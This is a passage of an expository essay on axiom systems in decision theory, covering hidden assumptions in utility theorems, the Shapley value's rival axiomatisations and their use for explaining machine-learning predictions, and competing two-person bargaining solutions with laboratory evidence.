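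Khan and Uyanık call an assumption hidden if a theorem's other assumptions already imply it. In 1954 Gerard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences have a continuous utility function, provided the space of options meets certain conditions, including connectedness. Completeness is a hidden assumption of this theorem if preferences aren't trivial. Removing it therefore doesn't make the theorem more general, and anyone who objects to completeness must also object to at least one of the other assumptions.

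Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons, has more precise terms than "technical". A necessary axiom holds in every case that has the representation. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) explains that a structural axiom excludes some cases that the representation would allow. The density condition in Cox's theorem is structural, because ordinary probabilities for finitely many events violate it.

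Another structural axiom, solvability, requires that one can always adjust one component of an option to make it exactly as good as another option. Suppose options are pairs of numbers ranked by their sum, and the second number must be rational. Then no pair starting with 0 is exactly as good as (√2, 0), so solvability fails even though the sum represents the ranking. Ghosh and colleagues quote Duncan Luce and Louis Narens, who wrote in 1983 that they had once thought weakening solvability was largely a technical matter but now knew this to be false.

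Continuity is necessary in the expected utility theorem because everyone who maximizes the expected value of a single real-valued utility function satisfies it. For representations by a set of utility functions, mixture continuity is still necessary but the Archimedean axiom isn't, as the first job seeker shows. Anyone who calls the Archimedean axiom a technicality is therefore assuming that one utility function is enough.

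### Is completeness boilerplate?

In the blog post *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, John Wentworth argues that many theorems include assumptions only because a proof needs a definite mathematical setting. One can usually relax this "boilerplate" and get a slightly weaker theorem with the same central idea. Completeness is one of Wentworth's examples. Some object that nobody has preferences over every possible state of the universe. Wentworth replies that the core of the proof still applies locally, since an agent without a utility function over some neighbourhood of states can be exploited using those states alone. Wentworth adds that not every objection to the theorem makes the mistake of attacking boilerplate.

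One commenter replied that people usually disagree about whether the weaker theorem keeps the central idea. In this commenter's view, informed critics already know the weaker claim and don't believe it because, unlike the original theorem, it is usually supported by hand-waving instead of a proof.

Wentworth's view works well for continuity if completeness, transitivity and independence hold. Hausner's theorem is a precise version of the result with continuity relaxed, and a single utility function still determines every comparison that small changes in probability wouldn't alter. Another commenter, who agrees that continuity is boilerplate, argues that real agents would ignore their infinitesimal preferences because thinking about them isn't worth the time. The missing equilibrium in matching pennies is an unusual exception.

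Relaxing completeness also yields a theorem, but its conclusion differs from Wentworth's. The first job seeker has no single utility function over any neighbourhood of jobs, since every neighbourhood contains pairs in which one job pays more and the other is more interesting. The expected utility proof doesn't show that anyone could exploit this. Showing that would take a separate argument about sequences of trades, and the critic is right to ask for it.

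Relaxing one assumption at a time can also fail. Someone who treats completeness and continuity as boilerplate might drop completeness as unrealistic but keep both kinds of continuity for convenience. Completeness would still follow, by McCarthy and Mikkola's theorem.

People can easily misjudge which assumptions a theorem needs. Wentworth's post opens with a theorem that any continuous, increasing function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs is addition on a different scale. A commenter pointed out that the theorem also needs associativity, the central condition in Cox's theorem. The average of two numbers meets all the stated conditions, but no change of scale can turn it into addition, because averaging a number with itself gives the same number.

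Even specialists can make mistakes when they relax a theorem's axioms. Robert Aumann's 1962 paper, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated. Adopting a stronger Archimedean condition was one way to repair the theorem.

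## The Shapley value and its several axiom systems

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what people earn by cooperating. Several very different-looking lists of axioms all lead to its formula, whereas weakening an axiom of the expected utility theorem usually leads to a different theory. The Shapley value is therefore a good case for asking whether a second list of axioms strengthens the argument for a formula or only repeats the first.

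A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for every coalition S, which is what the members of S can earn without anyone else. The empty coalition earns nothing, and players can divide money among themselves as they like. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each takes the amount by which their arrival raises the earnings of those already present. This amount is the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is its average over all orders of arrival:

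φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and the factor in front is the fraction of player orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose Lena has a left glove, Rob and Rita each have a right glove, and a pair is worth 1 and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. Lena completes a pair unless she arrives first, so she gets 2/3. Rob completes one only if the order is Lena, Rob, Rita, so he gets 1/6, and so does Rita.

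The core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving, gives a very different answer. Its only division gives Lena everything. If Rita got anything, Lena and Rob would have less than 1 between them and could do better as a pair. Likewise, if Rob got anything, Lena and Rita could do better as a pair.

### Shapley's proof

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. The usual modern list has four axioms:

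1. Efficiency: the payoffs add up to what all the players earn together.
2. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
3. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
4. Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's payoffs add too.

Shapley's own list had three axioms because one of them combined efficiency and the null player axiom, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows.

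The proof in Wiese's *Applied cooperative game theory* (2010) uses unanimity games, in which a coalition earns a fixed amount γ if it includes everyone in some group T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share γ equally. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, where γ can be negative, so additivity determines all the payoffs. For example, the glove game is the sum of three unanimity games, one with T = {Lena, Rob} and γ = 1, one with T = {Lena, Rita} and γ = 1, and one with all three players in T and γ = −1. Lena gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔ and Rob gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

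The proof needs no regularity condition. Under additivity alone, payoffs could respond to scaling a game like Hamel's nonlinear additive functions, but the other three axioms already fix the payoffs for every γ. Many current papers, such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), assume linearity, which covers scaling as well as addition, but the theorem doesn't require it.

Each axiom is necessary, because dropping any one of them lets in another rule.

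| Rule | Lena, Rob, Rita | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One fixed order (Lena, Rob, Rita) | 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal split | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nucleolus | 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

### The Banzhaf value and the nucleolus

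The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, giving each coalition equal weight. Lena adds 1 to three of the four coalitions that Rob and Rita can form, so she gets 3/4. The three players' values total 5/4, which is more than there is to divide, so the Banzhaf value can't be used to share money. But it makes sense as a measure of influence. In a yes/no vote, it is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin, and these probabilities need not add up to 1.

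The Banzhaf value also has its own uniqueness theorem. Wiese's list keeps the symmetry and null player axioms and adds two others. Under the first, a player's payoff depends only on that player's marginal contributions. Under the second, two players who merge into one get the sum of their previous payoffs. If Rob and Rita merge, they get ½, the same total the Banzhaf value gave them as separate players. The Shapley value gave them only ⅓ in total, so under it they gain by forming a cartel.

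A coalition's complaint against a division is what its members could earn on their own minus what they receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the glove game, it is the only division in the core.

The nucleolus violates additivity. Suppose that Lena, Rob and Rita can also earn 1 from a job that needs all three of them. If they negotiate the job separately from the gloves, the nucleolus divides the 1 equally, so Lena gets 4/3 in total and the others get 1/3 each. If they negotiate both deals as one game, the nucleolus gives Lena 1 and the others ½ each, because Rob and Rita can now use their consent to the job as leverage over the gloves. The Shapley value gives 1, ½ and ½ in either case. Additivity therefore implies that linking two negotiations never changes anyone's total, which is a strong claim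 about bargaining.

Additivity is easier to accept given what Shapley wanted the value for. *A value for n-person games* starts from the idea that players can evaluate every prospect they might face, and that having to play a game should count as one of these prospects. If the value is what taking part is worth to a player, then taking part in two unrelated games should be worth the sum. Additivity has less to recommend it if the value is read as an account of fair shares, yet Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, calls it the most essential of the four axioms.

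### Lists without additivity

In 1985 Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if the player's marginal contributions to all coalitions rise or stay the same. Young pointed out that a weaker condition, marginality, is enough. It requires only that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receive the same payoff in both.

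Pintér's *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a short proof whose method works well for the glove game. In a second game, Lena and Rob still earn 1 as a pair, but every other coalition earns nothing, including all three together. Rob's marginal contributions are the same as in the glove game: he adds 1 if he joins Lena alone, and otherwise nothing. Rita adds −1 if she joins the other two, and otherwise nothing. She makes the same contributions in a third game, in which all three together lose 1 and every smaller coalition earns nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, each player gets −⅓ in the third game. By marginality, Rita therefore gets −⅓ in the second game as well, which leaves ⅓ for Lena and Rob to share equally. Rob therefore gets ⅙ in the second game and, by marginality, also in the glove game.

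Young's axioms also determine a unique value if we consider only strictly monotone games, in which every player adds something to every coalition, whereas Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms do not. Such games have no null players, so the null player axiom never applies and an equal split satisfies Shapley's other three axioms.

Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) keeps efficiency and replaces the other axioms. Players earn money through meetings, called conferences, and a rule is fair if every conference benefits all its members equally. This leads to balanced contributions, which means that Rob would lose as much if Lena left as Lena would lose if Rob left. If Rob leaves, Lena and Rita split the pair's value equally, so Lena gets ½. If Lena leaves, Rob gets nothing. Lena's payoff minus ½ must therefore equal Rob's payoff and, by the same argument, Rita's. Since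 the three payoffs add up to 1, Rob and Rita get ⅙ each.

*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) describes balanced contributions, unlike additivity, as a fairness statement. One of Wiese's examples casts doubt on that description. A robber demands money from someone who can refuse and be injured. If the injury would be as bad for the victim as losing £1,000, and the fear of prosecution as bad for the robber as losing £200, balanced contributions sets the payment at £400, because refusal would then leave each of them £600 worse off than payment. The condition equalizes the force of the two threats, and whether that is fair depends on how the parties became able to make them.

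*Potential, Value, and Consistency* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1989) gives two further characterizations. The first uses a function P, called the potential, that assigns a number to every game. A player's payoff is the amount by which P falls if that player leaves, and these payoffs must add up to what the players earn together. Exactly one function meets this condition once P is set to zero for the game with no players. In the example, P is ½ for Lena and either of the others, 0 for Rob and Rita, and ⅔ for all three. So Lena gets ⅔ − 0 = ⅔, and Rob gets ⅔ − ½ = ⅙.

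The second uses consistency. Lena and Rob can check their shares by treating Rita as paid off and looking at the smaller game that remains. Suppose Lena could work with Rita instead of Rob, but would have to pay Rita ½, which is Rita's Shapley value in a game between the two of them. Lena's fallback is then ½ and Rob's is 0. Lena and Rob have ⅚ to divide, since Rita has taken ⅙. If each gets their fallback plus half of the remaining ⅓, Lena gets ⅔ and Rob gets ⅙, the same as before.

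The nucleolus is also consistent, but in another sense. Lena can now hire Rita for Rita's share in the *full* game, which is 0 under the nucleolus. Lena's fallback is therefore 1, so she keeps everything and Rob gets nothing, as before. Driessen reports that A. I. Sobolev characterized both rules with lists of axioms that differ only in how they define the smaller game. (Strictly, the theorem is about the prenucleolus, which can give players less than they could earn alone, but it coincides with the nucleolus here.) *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) has a different consistency axiom for each of three rules, including the Shapley value. Satisfying a consistency axiom is therefore weak evidence for any formula.

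### Do the lists corroborate one another?

Two lists of axioms that single out the same rule for the same games are logically equivalent, so they can be independent only in people's reasons for accepting them. There is a fair case for counting them separately in that sense. Someone who finds additivity arbitrary may have a firm view about balanced threats, and someone with no view about threats may think that pay should follow contribution. The most common objection to Shapley's proof is to additivity, and it does not defeat the other lists.

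*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) gives the Shapley value some support from outside the axioms, using a model of bargaining in which each player acts only in their own interest. A player chosen at random proposes a division, which everyone else must accept for it to take effect. If anyone refuses, there is a small chance that the proposer must leave with nothing. The players' average payoffs are then close to the Shapley value. This resembles an operational result, but it is sensitive to the rules. If everyone present is instead equally likely to be the one who leaves, Lena's average share falls from 2/3 to 4/9.

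The objection is that the lists overlap more than they seem to. They all require efficiency, and they all assume or imply that interchangeable players receive equal payoffs. Young's marginality also follows from Shapley's axioms. If a player makes the same marginal contributions in two games, that player is a null player in the difference between the games, so by additivity the player's payoff is the same in both. Anyone who accepts Shapley's list therefore accepts Young's, and Young's theorem shows that Shapley assumed more than necessary.

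Balanced contributions and the potential are even closer. If payoffs come from a potential, what i loses when j leaves is

P(N) − P(N∖i) − P(N∖j) + P(N∖{i, j}),

where N is the set of all players. Exchanging i and j changes nothing, so contributions balance. Conversely, if contributions balance, one can build a potential by adding up payoffs as the players join, because the total does not depend on the order.

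*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) has a more independent starting point. It replaces additivity with the requirement that no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by shifting earnings among its subgroups or by deliberately earning less. Someone could want this requirement without ever having thought about marginal contributions. But for efficient rules, the condition about shifting earnings is equivalent to a weaker form of marginality.

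Someone who thinks that competition should drive Rob's and Rita's shares to zero has to reject every one of these lists, and can do so because the Shapley value gives Rob credit for what he would add if he met Lena while Rita was absent, even though Rita is present. Since this objection applies to all four theorems, this critic would find them no more persuasive than one.

The number of theorems is also a poor guide because authors publish the lists of axioms that work. Most of the later authors already knew the formula they hoped to derive, and a plausible condition that leads to a different rule appears in print as a theorem about that rule, as Sobolev's did for the prenucleolus. The lists do support the limited claim that the Shapley value is the only choice if payoffs should be efficient, treat interchangeable players alike and depend on marginal contributions, and that no technical assumption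 is needed to rule out alternatives. They are much weaker evidence that payoffs *should* depend on marginal contributions.

### Explaining the predictions of models

The theorem has found a large new use in machine learning, where developers divide a model's prediction among its input features. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction and a reference point such as the average prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) calls the resulting uniqueness a coveted property for many applications. But a cooperative game needs a value for every coalition, and most models produce an output only when they have all their features. Developers therefore have to choose how to define the output when only some features are given, and the axioms don't determine that choice.

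Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much depends on this decision. In one of their examples, a model has two features, x and y, but its output is just y². In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often. In one very rare case both are 5, so the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. They ask how much each feature contributed to the difference of 22.5.

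One method replaces unknown features with their average behaviour in the cases that match the known ones. Knowing that x is 5 shows that this is the rare case, so the expected output is 25, and knowing y has the same effect. The features are therefore interchangeable in this game, so each gets 11.25, even though the model ignores x. Another method fills in the unknown features from a baseline case. If the baseline is x = 1 and y = 1, y gets 24 and x gets 0. Drawing the baseline at random from the data gives 22.5 to y and 0 to x.

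All three answers are Shapley values and satisfy the axioms. The null player axiom gives a zero share to a feature that adds nothing to the *game*, and under the first method x adds something because it carries information about y. That result might help an auditor looking for features that could stand in for one another, but it would badly mislead one checking that a lending model ignores an applicant's sex. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features. The first method gave nonzero shares to the other seven, while the baseline method gave them zero.

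Two methods can use the same baseline and still assign different shares to the features. For example, suppose the model is (x + y)³, the baseline is zero for both features, and the actual values are x = 5 and y = 1. Switching each feature from its baseline to its actual value in one jump gives x 170 and y 46. A related method, integrated gradients, raises both features gradually and gives 180 and 36. Each method has its own uniqueness theorem. The axioms for the jump method require that a feature's share not fall when its value rises, if the model is increasing in that feature. The axioms for integrated gradients instead require shares proportional to the features' values whenever the model depends only on their sum, an axiom few people would think of without the method in mind.

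Shapley values also depend on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for models that produce log-odds, a probability and a decision. Suppose an applicant starts with log-odds of −4, a steady job adds 3, savings add 2, and the bank lends if the total is positive. On the log-odds scale, the job gets 3 and the savings get 2. For the decision, they get equal credit because the applicant needed both.

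The list of players also matters. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that the method based on matching cases violates linearity because y's share in the model x + y² is not the sum of its shares in the models x and y². But they explained each of the two separate models using only the feature it mentions. If both features are players in all three models, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from x + y².

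They are right that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose 2017 paper introducing the SHAP method is the best-known work on the subject, were wrong to call symmetry redundant in Young's list. Crediting features in one fixed order satisfies the other conditions but can give a different answer from the Shapley value, as in the glove example. *Asymmetric Shapley values* deliberately drops symmetry to count only orders in which causes come before their effects.

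Additivity is useful in practice because it ensures that if a model averages many decision trees, its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by arguing that attribution forces a model into a linear form anyway, so it should preserve whatever linear structure the model already has. A critic can reply that most people want to understand one model, not a sum of two, and that a linear summary may be the wrong goal. For example, a lamp might light when exactly one of two switches is up. If both are up and the baseline is both down, each switch gets zero credit, even though flipping either would light the lamp. Dropping additivity would not help, because efficiency and symmetry already force both zeros.

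Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) treats linearity as one of six conditions and separately requires that adding a constant to a game leave the payoffs unchanged, which linearity usually helps to guarantee. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states that the Shapley framework is the only attribution method with the four properties, but then distinguishes an observational version, based on matching cases, from an interventional one. In a linear model, the interventional version gives each feature its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The observational version generally doesn't, so the framework can give two different attributions even for a model this simple.

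## Bargaining, where different axioms select different solutions

When two people bargain over a joint gain, replacing one axiom on the standard list is enough to change the solution, whereas every list of axioms for the Shapley value leads to the same formula.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described bargaining between two people using a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the two people can reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point is the pair they get if they don't agree. The utilities are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so each person's unit and zero point are arbitrary, and Nash put both zeros at the disagreement point. The feasible set is convex, because people who could agree on either of two plans could also agree to toss a coin between them.

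Suppose a music school will lend Xavier and Yara a studio for ten hours a week if they agree how to divide the time. Each hour is worth 1 unit of utility to Xavier and half a unit to Yara, who has no use for more than eight hours. Their gains x and y therefore satisfy x + 2y ≤ 10 and y ≤ 4.

### Nash's solution

In modern form, Nash's axioms are:

1. Efficiency: no other feasible agreement gives both people more.
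2. Symmetry: if exchanging the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still chosen.

(The last axiom is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.) The only solution that satisfies all four axioms maximizes the product xy. For the studio this gives (5, 2.5), or five hours each.

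Scale invariance lets us measure both gains in hours without changing the solution. Without Yara's limit, Xavier and Yara would then be in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency would give them five hours each. Restoring the limit removes only agreements that give Yara more than eight hours, so by independence they still get five each.

The general proof works the same way. We choose units that put the point with the greatest product at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have coordinates that sum to more than 2, because convexity would make a small step towards it from (1, 1) feasible, and that step would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set in which no coordinate sum exceeds 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence then requires the same choice from the original set.

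The proof needs no continuity axiom. In 1983 Hervé Moulin found an even shorter list of axioms. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls it probably the simplest and most elegant. It keeps independence and adds only that each person must get at least half of the most they could hope for. Without Yara's limit, those halves are 5 and 2.5, and giving both people that much takes all ten hours.

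Dropping symmetry allows one person to have more bargaining power. The solution then maximizes a weighted product, x^p · y^(1−p), as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Xavier's share of the studio hours is p, as long as this leaves Yara no more than eight hours.

### Three rivals

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that if the feasible set grows without changing the most one person could hope for, the other person must not end up with less. The resulting solution, which Howard Raiffa had described in 1953, gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could hope for. Xavier could hope for 10 and Yara for 4, and each can have 5/9 of that, so they get about (5.56, 2.22).

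The proof starts from a smaller symmetric set instead of a larger one. We can choose units that make each person's best possible gain 1, so the proposed solution is a point that gives them equal gains. This point, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the corners of a symmetric set inside the feasible one. Symmetry and efficiency select the point from the smaller set. Expanding to the full set changes neither person's best possible gain, so neither may lose, and neither can gain without the other losing.

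The egalitarian solution gives both people the same gain. In 1977 Ehud Kalai derived it from symmetry, efficiency, the arbitrariness of the zero points and a stronger kind of monotonicity, under which nobody loses when the feasible set grows. Xavier gets 3⅓ hours and Yara gets 6⅔, so each gains 3.33. This solution can be wasteful. If Yara had no use for more than four hours, both would gain 2, and the studio would stand empty for four hours that Xavier wants. Efficiency as stated above permits this, because no other agreement would give *both* of them more.

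The utilitarian solution maximizes the total gain, so Xavier gets all ten hours. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* derives a version of it from several classical axioms and a condition on negotiations that take place in stages. One of the classical axioms requires an efficient agreement whenever both people can get their best possible gains at once. Replacing this axiom with the efficiency axiom above allows only one more solution, the egalitarian one. Two rules that most people would regard as opposites therefore satisfy nearly the same axioms.

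| Solution | Gains with Yara's limit | Gains without it | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5, 2.5 | 5, 2.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.56, 2.22 | 5, 2.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33, 3.33 | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | no | yes | no |

There are many more solutions. Peitler requires that randomizing over actions never make anyone strictly better or worse off. Together with other standard axioms, this leads to relative utilitarianism, which maximizes the sum of each person's gain as a fraction of their best possible gain. An hour is a tenth of Xavier's best possible gain and an eighth of Yara's, so Yara gets eight hours and Xavier gets two.

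Relative utilitarianism maximizes the ordinary average of these two fractions, Nash's solution maximizes their geometric mean, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's maximizes the smaller of the two. Rachmilevitch credits Joel Sobel with a one-parameter family of averages that contains all three, much as the Rényi family contains several entropies. Sobel's family also includes the harmonic mean, which gives (5.28, 2.36).

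### When options appear or disappear

Removing Yara's limit does not change Nash's solution, but it raises her share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's from 4.44 hours to 5. Nash defended independence by arguing that two people who would settle on five hours each should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain other agreements. Ruling out nine hours for Yara, which neither expected, gives them no reason to change that split.

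The philosophical paper *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against the axiom. One reason to doubt it is that a compromise has to balance two claims, and a claim may depend on how much someone stood to gain. If an arbitrator wants to satisfy both musicians' wishes to the same degree, he or she should take it into account when Yara finds a use for the ninth and tenth hours. But this makes the division depend on the most each person could imagine getting, which may have little to do with any agreement they would consider.

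Monotonicity looks harder to reject. Suppose the musicians get a new option, a joint recording that takes all ten hours and gains Xavier 10 and Yara 2. They can also draw lots between this and the old agreements. For any gain to Xavier above 2, Yara can now gain more than before, but Nash's solution moves from (5, 2.5) to (9, 2.25). Yara loses, so she would have had a reason not to mention the recording. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution moves to (6.92, 2.77), so both gain.

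A defender of Nash can reply that the recording also raises Xavier's loss for each unit Yara gains from 2 units to 4, which is a reason to give her somewhat less. And new options can still harm someone under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Removing Yara's limit adds options but lowers Xavier's gain from 5.56 to 5. Their axiom doesn't rule this out, because Yara's best possible gain has changed. Requiring that new options never harm anyone leads to Kalai's egalitarian solution, which means giving up scale invariance.

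As Rachmilevitch notes, no solution can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with Nash's other three axioms. Rachmilevitch tries to connect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions by requiring that each player get at least the smaller of the two payoffs these solutions would give them. Adding independence to this requirement yields the Nash solution, and adding monotonicity yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The result clarifies how the two are related, but an axiom defined in terms of both solutions can't be a reason to adopt either.

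### Comparing people's gains

The argument for scale invariance is strong, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no way to compare one person's unit of utility with another's. Doubling Yara's units, so that an hour is worth 1 to each musician, doesn't change either musician's preferences. But it changes the egalitarian solution from 3⅓ and 6⅔ hours to five each. The utilitarian solution no longer favours Xavier, and now allows any division that uses the full ten hours and gives Yara at most eight.

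Egalitarians and utilitarians can answer that such comparisons can be meaningful even if the theorem doesn't use them. Most people are confident that a meal matters more to someone who is starving than to someone who has just eaten, and an arbitrator who ignored this would seem unfair. The axiom therefore excludes information that many people consider essential to fairness.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* raises doubts about the textbook view that scale-invariant solutions involve no comparisons between people. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is scale-invariant, but it compares the fraction of their best possible gain that each person receives.

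Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also reflect attitudes to risk, so Nash's solution depends on how cautious each party is. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants to be high and the Union wants to be low. If both are risk-neutral, Nash's solution sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3. This is plausible as a prediction, since a country that fears a breakdown will concede more, but an arbitrator who imposed it would be penalizing the country for being cautious. Kıbrıs distinguishes these two readings of a bargaining solution and attributes the predictive one to Nash.

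### Games that lead to each solution

If a solution predicts what bargainers will do, it should agree with a model of how they bargain. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns making offers until one of them accepts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied a version in which each refusal carries a small risk that negotiations break down for good.

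With a risk of 10%, Xavier offers the division (5.26, 2.37) when it is his turn, and Yara offers (4.74, 2.63) when it is hers. Yara accepts 2.37 because refusing would give her a 90% chance of 2.63, which is worth the same, and Xavier accepts 4.74 for the same reason. Each player's gain under the other's offer is 0.9 times the gain under their own, so the product of the two gains is the same for both offers. As the risk shrinks to zero, the offers converge from opposite sides on the division where this product is greatest.

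This result supports Nash's solution without assuming any of his axioms. It also supports his independence axiom for this kind of bargaining, because neither musician ever considers giving Yara more than eight hours. Binmore and his co-authors got the same limit when people agree because of impatience rather than risk, provided the utilities reflect that impatience and the disagreement point is chosen correctly.

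*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that those provisos matter a good deal. If one person is less patient, the limit is a weighted Nash solution. If Xavier discounts the future at twice Yara's rate, he gets a third of the hours. This is also the egalitarian division, but an egalitarian would not accept impatience as the reason for it. If each person instead loses a fixed amount per round of waiting, whoever loses less gets all or nearly all of the surplus. With three patient people taking turns, any division can be an equilibrium.

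The game also helps to identify the disagreement point. Suppose Yara could leave for another studio, where she would gain 2. Economists often treat such an outside offer as the disagreement point, which would raise her gain under Nash's solution to 3.5. In the alternating-offers game, the offer doesn't change the outcome, because she already expects 2.5 and has no reason to leave. Nash's axioms apply only once the disagreement point is given, so they don't determine which treatment is right.

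Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is also the outcome of a game, which Moulin published in 1984. Each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes an agreement. The other player can reject it and name a different one. If the proposer accepts that one, it takes effect only with the probability that the proposer bid. If Xavier wins with a bid of p, Yara can get her best outcome with probability p by rejecting his proposal, so he has to offer her 4p and keeps 10 − 8p. If Yara wins with the same bid, she has to offer him 10p. Xavier is indifferent between winning and losing when 10 − 8p = 10p, so p is 5/9 and the gains are (5.56, 2.22).

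Binmore and colleagues doubt that "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense. The doubt is reasonable, because few negotiations look like Moulin's auction, whereas people haggling in a market take turns making offers. But a skilled theorist can often find a game that supports a given formula, just as anyone can find axioms for one. Kıbrıs reports that Eiichi Miyagawa designed a class of games that covers every solution that maximizes a suitable function of the gains. Hu's *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints* extends Rubinstein's game to support both Nash's solution and a group of Kalai's solutions that includes the egalitarian one. A supporting game therefore counts as evidence only if people bargain in roughly the way it describes.

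A game's rules can also build in the disputed axiom. In Eric van Damme's game, each bargainer names a solution instead of a share. If the resulting demands conflict, nobody may get more than they have just demanded, and the bargainers apply their solutions again to the options that remain. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both to name Nash's. Suppose Xavier names Kalai and Smorodinsky's and Yara names Nash's. Xavier's demand falls from 5.56 to 5.26 after one round and keeps falling towards 5, because each cut lowers the most he could get. Yara's demand stays at 2.5, because removing unchosen options never affects Nash's solution.

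### Laboratory results

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of subjects under three sets of conditions. The agreements conformed to symmetry and independence but consistently violated scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare their gains with the other person's whenever they can.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, let subjects negotiate freely and found support for efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not for scale invariance. The five axioms are incompatible, so at least one had to fail. Theorists have mostly argued about independence, whereas Rachmilevitch lists scale invariance among the widely accepted axioms.

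Equal division was the most common agreement in Navarro and Veszteg's sample, and some subjects accepted it even when they would have done better by refusing. On average, "deal-me-out" came closest to the data. This solution divides the money equally unless someone could get more than half by walking away, in which case that person gets just that amount. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both performed poorly.

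Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total available. Subjects still exploited a strong position less than theory predicts.

These results count against both scale-invariant solutions as predictions of how people divide money face to face. They don't refute either theorem, and they are weak evidence about the axioms as applied to utility, because the experimenters observed how much money people received but not how much they valued it. For example, disliking unequal splits lowers the utility someone gets from a large share. The popularity of equal division also doesn't show that it is fair when one person needs the money more.

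### One concept or several

All four solutions follow from their axioms, so "fair bargain" can't be a single concept that leads to the same formula from any plausible set of axioms. This is partly because the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean the deal that two equally skilled hagglers would reach, equal satisfaction of two claims, equal benefit, or the greatest total benefit. The disputed axioms are easier to judge once someone has chosen among these meanings. The case for Nash's solution is good for hagglers who take turns and fear a breakdown. An arbitrator may have no such guide, and the wish to be fair may not settle the choice between equal gains and equal fractions.

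Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation with a company 2,000 times larger over how to divide savings of $5 million, and observes that when two ways of looking at a problem lead to different divisions, each side picks the one that favours it. Xavier would presumably argue for utilitarianism and Yara for equality.

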